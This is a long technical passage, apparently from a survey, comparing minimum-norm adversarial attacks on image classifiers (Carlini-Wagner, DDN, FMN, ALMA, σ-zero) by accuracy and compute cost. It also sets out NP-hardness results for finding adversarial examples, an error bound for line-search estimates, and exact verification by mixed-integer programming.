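In the linear example, a large c does no harm because the minimum doesn't move. But the optimiser starts at the original image and takes small steps, and when c is large, the first steps depend almost entirely on f. If the boundary is curved, the search then crosses it wherever f falls fastest and can settle far from the closest point. When Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations.

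### The Carlini-Wagner attack in full

For a target class t, the ℓ2 attack searches for the w that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z* − Z_t, −κ), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Here Z_t is the target's logit at x′ and Z* is the largest of the other logits. The constant κ sets how confident the misclassification must be, and it is 0 for a minimal perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after comparing seven losses on 1,000 MNIST examples. With random target classes, it succeeded every time, and its perturbations averaged 3.47. The same formula applied to softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the usual choice in earlier attacks, also succeeded every time, but its perturbations averaged 4.35, about 25% larger.

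Probabilities work badly in the loss because of the shape of the softmax. Along the line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost steadily, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. The search needs an enormous c to get moving on the flat part, but the same c overwhelms the distance term on the steep part. One loss based on probabilities needed an average c of a million. The logit difference has a roughly constant slope, so one value of c can work along the whole path.

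The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. Carlini and Wagner also tried two forms of clipping. Clipping inside the objective gave an average perturbation of 4.11, and it leaves a zero gradient for any pixel that has gone past its limit. Clipping after each step is simpler and gave an average of 3.41, though it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The tanh substitution was no better than this simpler method in practice. It also makes extreme pixels slow to move, because a small change in w shifts a pixel of value p in proportion to 2p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.99.

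An outer binary search looks for the smallest c that works. It runs the whole optimisation with one value of c, then tries a smaller value if the run found an adversarial example and a larger one if it didn't. On MNIST, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the one at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures only compare values of c, so they don't bound the distance to the true minimum. Gradient descent can still end in a local minimum, and Carlini and Wagner recommend restarting from several random points near the image.

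Each run of the attack targets one class. To find the nearest boundary, Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class and kept the closest result, which takes nine runs on a ten-class problem. Later comparisons usually run the attack once, setting f to the original class's logit minus the largest other logit. Carlini and Wagner describe such untargeted attacks as more efficient but often less accurate.

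### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack first runs the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the misclassification. It then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest, repeating these steps until the ℓ2 attack fails.

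The ℓ∞ norm has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have similar changes, reducing one makes the other the largest, and the search can alternate between them. The ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever every change is below it. Reaching 0.13, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance on MNIST for the easiest target class, takes about 20 reductions. Each reduction requires a new optimisation, which starts from the previous solution to save steps.

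### What the outer search costs

Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 400,000 passes for one image and one target. The usual schedule in later work is nine values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 180,000 passes.

Early stopping reduces the total. In Rony and colleagues' 2018 tests, this schedule required an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, so these averages amount to roughly 108,000, 72,000 and 43,000 passes.

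Most of these steps add little. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) found that cutting the steps per value of c from 10,000 to 1,000 left the median perturbation unchanged, at 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on ImageNet. With 1,000 steps, the attack used about 16,000 passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 14,500 on ImageNet.

Shortening the schedule much further does affect the result. In the 2018 tests, the median ImageNet perturbation was 0.40 with the full schedule but 0.96 with 100 steps at a single c, even though the team had tuned the settings for the short run. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) used nine values of c with 250 steps each, at most 4,500 passes. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the median was 0.67 with the best settings for each image and 0.86 with one setting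 for all images.

### The results of 2016–17

The Carlini-Wagner attack found much smaller ℓ2 perturbations than DeepFool, averaging 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. For ℓ∞, its main advantage was that it succeeded more reliably. An attack that repeats small fast-gradient steps found slightly smaller perturbations for the easiest target class on CIFAR-10 (0.0078 against 0.0092), but it succeeded less often on hard targets on ImageNet.

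Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact run times because they had optimised some implementations far more than others. They reported that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, and that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

The attack became best known for defeating defensive distillation. This defence trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, before the softmax. A second network of the same design then learns, with the same division, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network is used without the division, so its logits are far larger than usual. Their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The softmax then gives the predicted class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and attacks that use this gradient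 cannot change the input.

Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the logits directly, so its gradient does not vanish. Distillation may still have had some effect, since the average distance grew from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

### Decoupling Direction and Norm

Rony and colleagues' 2018 attack, DDN for short, has no penalty weight. It holds the perturbation δ at a chosen length ε and uses gradients only to improve the direction. Each iteration has three operations:

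1. Add to δ a step of length α in the direction that most increases the cross-entropy loss for the original class.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial, and by 1 + γ if it isn't.
3. Rescale δ to length ε and clip the pixels to their permitted range.

The length starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. One hundred reductions of 5% would shrink the length to about 0.006, which is roughly the smallest perturbation that an 8-bit image can represent.

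On the earlier curved boundary x₂ = x₁², DDN starts from (1, 0) and raises ε to 1.05 because that point isn't adversarial. It then reduces ε by 5% in each of the next 13 iterations, reaching 0.539 with the point still on the adversarial side. The true minimum is 0.538, and DeepFool stopped at 0.552. DDN needs 14 gradients compared with DeepFool's three, but it keeps improving the perturbation's direction as the length shrinks.

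The following results give the median ℓ2 perturbation and the total time for 1,000 images on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end graphics card from 2017:

| Dataset | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.45, 1.5 s | 1.43, 15 s | 1.41, 857 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.133, 4.7 s | 0.132, 48 s | 0.145, 1,793 s |
| ImageNet | 0.323, 594 s | 0.319, 5,934 s | 0.398, 127,756 s |

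With 100 steps, DDN's median perturbation size was within 3% of Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and smaller on the other two datasets, and DDN ran about 200 to 600 times faster. On ImageNet it took 0.6 seconds per image. The team processed images in batches of 50 to 1,000, so dividing the total time by 1,000 understates how long a single image takes on its own.

DDN didn't always find the closest adversarial example. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median perturbation was smaller than DDN's, at 0.266. However, DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, and the team reports rounding pixels to 256 levels only for DDN. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, DDN's average perturbation was 1.84. Taking the smallest perturbation from DDN, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner for each image lowered the average to 1.69.

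### Fast Minimum-Norm

DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and starts with a better guess for the radius. Let L be the original class's logit minus the largest other logit. The rule for the radius ε depends on what the search has found:

- Until the first adversarial example, ε is ‖δ‖ + L/‖∇L‖_q. This adds DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance to the current length.
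- After that, if the current point is not adversarial, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current point is adversarial, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the length of the best example so far if that is smaller.

FMN then takes a gradient step to reduce L and moves δ to the nearest point within the radius. For ℓ2 it scales δ down, and for ℓ∞ it limits each pixel's change to ε. For ℓ0 it keeps only the ε largest changes. For ℓ1 it reduces every change by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero. DDN always stretches δ to the full radius, whereas FMN doesn't lengthen a shorter δ. Pintor and colleagues argue that the stretching hinders the search under other norms, especially sparse ones. They also let γ decay to 0.0001 so that the radius settles instead of oscillating around the boundary.

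On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, 1,000 steps of Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) gave a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner. FMN's lead was larger for ℓ1, at 3.04 against 3.75 for the Brendel-Bethge attack. The FMN figures take the best of 12 runs for each image, using six settings and two starting points. With one setting for all images, FMN's ℓ2 median rose by 10% to 0.67, slightly above DDN's 0.66, and its ℓ1 median rose by 41% to 4.28. FMN is therefore sensitive to its settings, and *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for good ones.

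On the same network, an ℓ2 query took about 25 ms on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack took 84 ms because it computes a gradient for every class. FMN came within 10% of its final ℓ2 distance after 28 queries, so a user could stop well before 1,000. But the number of queries needed to get that close varied from 7 to 190 across seven networks, and for ℓ1 it reached 631. Nothing during a run shows how close the current distance is to the final one, so a user can't tell when to stop.

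### The augmented Lagrangian attack

Rony and colleagues' 2020 attack, ALMA, returns to a weighted sum but updates the weight at every step. It measures progress towards misclassification with a ratio,

m = (Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where Z_y is the original class's logit. The ratio is positive while the original prediction holds and negative once it has changed. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves m the same, so the inflated logits of a distilled network don't affect it.

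ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty P(m), whose shape depends on a weight μ and a steepness ρ. The slope of the penalty at the current m supplies a new candidate for the weight:

- μ + 2μρm + ½ρ²m² if m is zero or more
- μ / (1 − ρm)² if m is negative

In runs of 1,000 steps, the updated weight is 90% of the old weight plus 10% of the candidate. With μ and ρ both 1, if m = 0.5, the candidate is 2.125 and the weight rises to 1.11. If m = −0.5, the candidate is 0.44 and the weight falls to 0.94. The weight grows until the prediction changes and then shrinks, which allows the distance term to move the image back toward the original. Carlini-Wagner must complete a run before it can determine whether to raise or lower c, whereas ALMA adjusts its weight after every gradient.

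Textbook augmented Lagrangian methods nearly finish one optimisation before each update of the weight, which the team found too slow for attacks. Updating at every step made the weight unstable, so they added the averaging, which reduced the final perturbation on one MNIST digit from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, the attack also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and m has not improved by at least 5%.

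The team gave passes instead of run times, because passes don't depend on hardware or programming. Their median ℓ2 distances, averaged over three networks per dataset, were:

| Attack | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 14,500 to 16,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 200 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| FMN, 100 steps | 200 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 200 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
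| DDN, 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10, ALMA needed 200 passes to match what Carlini-Wagner achieved with about 16,000. Short runs worked less well on MNIST, where three of the four networks had been trained against attacks. ALMA's median distance there was 2.38 after 100 steps and 1.61 after 1,000. On one of those networks, Carlini-Wagner found adversarial examples for only 3% of the images, while ALMA with 1,000 steps found them for all. For ℓ1 on ImageNet, ALMA's median distance of 12.1 was much worse than FMN's 7.6, although FMN failed on about 6% of the images.

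ALMA can also minimise other distances, since it needs only their gradients. Its developers used it with CIEDE2000, a standard measure of visible colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of a neural network.

### Sparse perturbations

EAD, an early sparse attack, adapts Carlini-Wagner's penalty to the ℓ1 norm and also has to search for c. In the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10, with nine values of c and 1,000 steps each, EAD took about 6,400 passes and found a median ℓ1 perturbation of 5.44. FMN reached 3.54 with 2,000 passes.

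For ℓ0, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changes with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, close to a full count, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Their objective adds two terms:

- the smooth count divided by the number of input values, which is always less than 1
- a loss equal to 1 plus the logit gap while the original class leads, and 0 once it doesn't

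Every adversarial example therefore scores below 1, while points that keep their class score at least 1, so the attack needs no penalty weight. After each gradient step, the attack sets any change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold rises when the image is adversarial, which removes more changes, and falls when it isn't.

On an ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 input values, where a value is one colour channel of one pixel. The Brendel-Bethge attack changed 7 and FMN changed 12. All three used about 2,000 passes, but on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, σ-zero took an average of 1.2 seconds, FMN 0.7 and the Brendel-Bethge attack 232. The Brendel-Bethge attack also solves an optimisation problem at each step, which the pass count doesn't include. This step is quick for some norms but evidently not for ℓ0 on large images.

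An attack can stop at the first adversarial example it finds if the goal is only to check whether one exists within a fixed limit. With a limit of 100 changed values on the same network, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images and needed an average of 190 passes and 0.06 seconds. Stopping early saves time only on unstable predictions, because the attack runs for all 2,000 passes when it finds no adversarial example.

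### Recent work and the cost of each method

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how much FMN's ℓ1 version and two other attacks could change any single colour value. In FMN, this required replacing only the step that moves δ back within the radius. Caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. Such a combined limit could describe sensor noise that is bounded both in total and at each pixel.

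Scionis and colleagues run several minimum-norm attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation. They use a greedy procedure to divide a total number of passes among the attacks, according to how much each attack improves the result per extra pass. Some attacks receive only 100 to 200 passes because further passes rarely help. The combined totals still range from 4,000 to 12,000 passes, so much of the computation saved by the faster attacks goes toward making the estimate more reliable.

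The table below gives typical totals for one image and one run.

| Method | Norms | Passes per input | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, three steps | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and other ℓp | 34 with ten candidate classes | A gradient for every candidate class |
| SuperDeepFool | ℓ2 | 25 to 52 gradients, plus forward passes | Repeated returns to the boundary |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary, 100 iterations | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | About 1,200 with ten classes | A gradient for every class, and restarts |
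| Brendel-Bethge | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | About 40 for 20 steps, 2,000 for 1,000 steps | Steps, plus a separate optimisation at each one |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | ℓ2 | Up to 180,000 | A complete run for each value of c |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | ℓ2 | Up to 18,000 | A complete run for each value of c |
| EAD, 9 × 1,000 steps | ℓ1 | About 6,400 on CIFAR-10 | A complete run for each value of c |
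| DDN, 100 to 1,000 steps | ℓ2 | 200 to 2,000 | Number of steps |
| FMN, 100 to 1,000 steps | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 200 to 2,000 | Number of steps, and extra runs to find good settings |
| ALMA, 100 to 1,000 steps | ℓ1, ℓ2, perceptual distances | 200 to 2,000 | Number of steps |
| σ-zero, 1,000 steps | ℓ0 | 2,000 | Number of steps |

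## What theory proves about hardness and error

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and their successors sometimes return perturbations much larger than the minimum, and their output doesn't show when this has happened. Complexity theory indicates that no fast algorithm can avoid such errors on every network. Under extra conditions, a fast estimate can still have a bounded error. Brau and colleagues proved such a bound in 2022 for smooth classifiers and inputs close to the decision boundary.

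### NP-complete problems

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every setting of n on/off switches isn't efficient in this sense, because each extra switch doubles the work.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts from a logical formula such as

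(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or not c).

Each bracket is a clause of three literals, each a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Anyone can check a proposed choice quickly, but finding one that works may take very long. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as 3-SAT does. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A new problem can be proved NP-hard with a reduction, which is an efficient way to translate every 3-SAT formula into an instance of that problem.

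### Turning a formula into a classifier

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that, given linear limits on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, deciding whether any permitted input produces a permitted output is NP-complete. The argument expresses logic as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of a clause's three literals is true and 0 if none is. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

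The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which breaks the proof. If every input is 0.5, then every literal is 0.5, the three literals in a clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude such inputs, but the condition they placed on it holds for every input from 0 to 1, so it excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange (2022) corrected this error in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that a suitable input can always be written with a manageable number of digits, which the original proof had not done. The original conclusion still holds, and they proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

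Their proof also shows that the problem is hard because we don't know which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the question can be answered in polynomial time with linear programming. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time.

Looking for adversarial examples is a special case of the general question, but it is no easier. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that, given a ReLU classifier, an input x and a radius ε, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within ε of x has a different predicted class. The result covers ℓ∞ and the other ℓp norms, and it holds whether the attacker wants a particular class or any wrong class.

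The reduction starts from an image whose pixels are all 0.5 and sets ε to 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a perturbation can reach any image with pixels between 0 and 1. Each pixel represents a variable in the formula, which is true if the pixel is above 0.5 and false otherwise. The classifier assigns the starting image to class 0. It assigns any other image to class 1 if its variable values satisfy the formula, and to class 0 if they don't. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

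A network from Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact version of this classifier. For a pixel a, the literal "a" has the value 2(a − 0.5) and "not a" has the value 2(0.5 − a), both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Each clause adds up its three literals and caps the sum at 1, and the output M is the total over all m clauses. We can use M as the logit for class 1 and the constant m − 0.5 as the logit for class 0. For the two-clause formula above, the constant is 1.5:

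| Image (a, b, c) | Clauses satisfied | M | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the starting image | not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | first only | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | both | 2 | 1 |

The third image is an adversarial example, and it solves the formula. Wurm proves that no image scores higher than the black-and-white image it rounds to, so intermediate pixel values don't help the attacker here.

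If the formula has no solution, M never exceeds m − 1, and the classifier has no adversarial example at any distance, so approximating the minimum distance is also NP-hard. An attack that always came within a factor of ten of the minimum would find an adversarial example whenever one existed, and would therefore solve 3-SAT. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any factor is also NP-hard.

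The attacks in the previous two sections all stop after a limited number of passes. Unless P = NP, each of them must therefore fail badly on some networks, whatever step size or penalty weight it uses.

A single forward pass is enough to check an adversarial example, but Marro and Lombardi point out that proving none exists within ε is coNP-complete. Short proofs of stability therefore probably don't exist for every network. Marro and Lombardi nevertheless propose Counter-Attack, a scheme that runs an attack on each input at prediction time.

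### What a worst-case result leaves open

These theorems are about the hardest networks of each size. A network that encodes a logical formula may be very different from one that has learned to recognise road signs. Marro and Lombardi chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data, and Marro and Lombardi say such proofs are still very difficult except in special cases.

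NP-completeness also describes how running time grows, not how long a particular network will take. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. In the worst case, a solver would have to examine 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but theirs skipped large parts of the search by leaving many ReLUs undecided.

A little random noise in the weights does not, in general, make hard networks easy to verify exactly. Soltanalian (2026) proved this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. In the setting of the proof, an adversary picks a network, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, then changes every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact method has a polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might pick.

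The proof uses formulas in which either all m clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them must be false. In Soltanalian's network, each false clause lowers the maximum output by 1/3, so the maximum outputs in the two cases fall on opposite sides of a threshold, each at least m/60 from it. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m but is smaller, and it changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). The adversary still chooses the original network, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard.

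A fast method might still work well on the networks that engineers deploy, or on inputs that meet some extra condition. Brau and colleagues studied the second possibility in their 2022 paper on minimal perturbations, using the condition that inputs are close to the decision boundary.

### Searching along a single line

Whereas DeepFool computes a new gradient after every step, Brau and colleagues compute one only at the original input and follow that direction in a straight line until the class changes. For two classes with score f, the estimate t is the smallest positive number that solves

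f(x + tν) = 0, where ν = −sign(f(x)) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

This has a single unknown, so root-finding methods apply. The team tried Newton's method and bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains a change of class. Before bisecting, they tested a maximum distance b, then b/2, b/4 and so on, and started from the smallest of these at which the class had changed. This makes bisection more likely to find the first crossing, but it can still miss one between two tested points.

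They extend the method to more than two classes in two ways:

- **Closest Boundary** runs a separate search for each other class, along the gradient of the gap between the original class's logit and that class's logit. It returns the shortest distance found.
- **Fast Outer Boundary** runs one search on the gap between the original class's logit and the largest other logit. The direction therefore depends on whichever class is second at the original input.

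With bisection, each search takes about 17 forward passes and one backward pass. Fast Outer Boundary needs no more than one search, regardless of the number of classes. Closest Boundary needs nine searches for ten classes, which take about 150 forward passes in total. For 43 classes, it needs about 700 forward passes.

On the parabola x₂ = x₁² from the DeepFool section, the score is x₂ − x₁² and its gradient at (1, 0) is (−2, 1). The line through (1, 0) in that direction consists of the points (1 − 2s, s), where the score is −4s² + 5s − 1. This is zero at s = 1/4 and s = 1. The first crossing is at (0.5, 0.25), a distance t = √5/4 ≈ 0.559 from (1, 0). The true distance is 0.538, so the estimate is 3.9% too large. DeepFool's error before its final enlargement was 2.6%.

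The second crossing, at (−1, 1), is 2.236 away. A root-finder that returned this point would give a valid upper bound, but one four times too large.

### The error bound

Any crossing is a point on the boundary, so d(x) ≤ t always holds. Brau and colleagues proved a bound in the other direction too. For each ρ between √2 and 2, there is a width σ such that every input less than σ from the boundary satisfies

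t/ρ < d(x) ≤ t.

To prove this, let p be the closest boundary point to x, at distance d. Suppose the gradient at x is within an angle α of the perpendicular to the boundary at p, and the boundary near p stays within βd of its tangent plane, where β = cos 2α. A line that leaves x at an angle α to the perpendicular must advance d + βd in the perpendicular direction to get past the region within βd of the plane. Its length at that point is (1 + β)d / cos α, which simplifies to 2d cos α. The class has changed by then, so t is at most 2d cos α, and ρ is 2 cos α.

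Both conditions hold close enough to a smooth boundary, and σ measures how close is enough. The team derived a lower limit for σ from two properties of the classifier near its boundary. One is G, the smallest length of the gradient. The other is H, the largest rate at which the gradient changes, which comes from the second derivatives and measures curvature. The value of ρ that makes this limit largest is about 1.461, for which

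σ ≥ 0.135 G/H.

At this setting the gradient may be up to 43 degrees off, but the boundary may depart from its tangent plane by only about 7% of d. A linear classifier has H = 0, so the bound holds at any distance. If the gradient nearly vanishes or abruptly changes direction somewhere near the boundary, the zone where the bound is known to hold may be extremely thin.

With σ known, an engineer could test a prediction against any disturbance size ε below σ. The prediction is unstable if t < ε and stable if t > ρε. Between these values, the test is inconclusive. The test is also valid for inputs further than σ from the boundary, since they are stable at ε. The method therefore certifies every input as stable up to t/ρ or σ, whichever is smaller.

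For the parabola, G is 1 and H is 2, so the formula guarantees a σ of only 0.067. At (1, 0), t/ρ is 0.383, below the true distance of 0.538, but the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.067, about an eighth of the true distance.

Using t/ρ beyond σ can produce a false certificate. Starting from (0, 2), where DeepFool also missed the closest boundary point, t is 2 and t/ρ is 1.37, which is more than the true distance of 1.32.

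### Tests on four datasets

Brau and colleagues tested both strategies on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. They used a different network for each dataset, and all the networks were small by current standards.

The true distances were unknown, so the team estimated them with an iterative penalty method similar to Carlini-Wagner. It tries 12 penalty weights by bisection, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. For a few images, this method gave a larger distance than DeepFool or DDN, so the published reference distance is the smallest of the three results. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for correctly classified images with a reference distance below 2.0 (MNIST and traffic signs) or 0.5 (the other two). The first two rows use bisection.

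| Method | Network evaluations | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Outer Boundary | 16–17 | 1.645 | 0.455 | 0.508 | 2.221 |
| Closest Boundary | 16–17 per class | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 |
| DeepFool | 2–3 per class | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 |
| Iterative penalty | 30,000–51,000 | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 |
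| Reference | – | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 |

Closest Boundary did better than DeepFool on MNIST but worse on the other three datasets. Its averages were 25% to 71% above the reference. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, its average was more than 1.461 times the reference, so the error bound must fail for some of these images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only images close to the boundary, where the estimates were much more accurate.

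To find out how close an image has to be, the team estimated σ from the data. They took a random 60% of the test images and recorded the smallest reference distance at which t was more than ρ times the reference. With ρ = 1.461, they obtained these values:

| Strategy and root-finder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest Boundary, bisection | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
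| Closest Boundary, Newton | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Fast Outer Boundary, bisection | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Newton's method did badly on two datasets, probably because it sometimes converges to a later crossing. Fast Outer Boundary has the further disadvantage that its score has a kink wherever the second-placed class changes, even if every logit is smooth.

Even the best of these zones contains few images. Between 715 and 970 images per dataset were within the estimated σ for Closest Boundary. They made up 11% to 16% of the images in the comparison, which had already excluded those furthest from the boundary.

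### Testing the guarantee

The team then attacked each image with DDN, DeepFool and two fixed-radius attacks, limiting the perturbation to t/ρ. If the estimated σ were correct, no attack could succeed on an image closer to the boundary than σ. None did on MNIST or the traffic signs, but the paper's text reports one success each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while a figure caption gives three and five. In a separate comparison with the reference distances, t/ρ was too high for between 0.12% and 0.54% of the images within the estimated σ on each of the four datasets.

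These failure rates are low for a method that needs so little compute. In the same comparison, CLEVER, the gradient-sampling method that Goodfellow criticised, produced a supposed lower bound above the reference distance for 32% to 67% of the images. However, the test gave CLEVER only 20 evaluations per class instead of the recommended 512,000.

For a certificate, though, a single failure shows that the assumed σ was too large. The estimate is the smallest distance at which anyone has seen the bound fail, and an untested image might break it at a shorter distance. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound on the true σ, but a certificate needs a lower bound. Estimating σ therefore runs into the same difficulty that attacks have with d(x).

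The reference makes this worse because it comes from heuristic attacks, so any error in it is an overestimate. Suppose t is 0.70, the true distance is 0.45 and the reference is 0.50. The true ratio of 1.56 breaks the bound, but the measured ratio of 1.40 seems to satisfy it. In their January 2022 preprint, Brau and colleagues used only the iterative penalty method as the reference and estimated σ for Fast Outer Boundary at 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on the traffic signs. With the better reference in the published version, the estimates fell to 0.04 and 0.15, though the random choice of images may explain part of the change.

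Computing σ from the formula would avoid these problems, but it requires the smallest gradient and the largest curvature over the whole region around the boundary. Brau and colleagues say these are not easy to derive for a general network. ReLU networks also violate the theorem's assumption that the classifier is smooth, because their gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Brau and colleagues suggest treating such a network as a coarse approximation of a smooth function, but that function's gradient would have to change very quickly near each jump. If it changed by G over a distance of 0.001, H would be about 1,000 G, and the formula would guarantee a σ of only about 0.0001.

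The team proposes changing the network instead of the search, by training more regular models, for which σ would be larger. They point to recent networks whose design limits the length of the gradient.

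## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

In theory, a fast attack can overestimate the distance to the closest adversarial example by any factor. To measure the error on trained networks, researchers compare an attack's distance with the true minimum, which a solver can compute if the network is small. On networks with up to 80,000 parameters, the best result from a pool of seven attacks was only 2% to 4% too large on average, though single attacks did worse. In an earlier study, many of the Carlini-Wagner attack's distances were more than 40% too large.

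### How an exact attack works

An exact attack finds the closest adversarial example and proves that none is closer. This is possible for a ReLU network because the network is linear once we know which ReLUs are on. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The paper's tool, MIPVerify, passes this program to a standard commercial solver.

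Take a ReLU with input z and output h = max(0, z), and suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on. Four linear constraints then reproduce the ReLU exactly:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u·a force h = 0. When a = 1, h ≥ z and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) force h = z.

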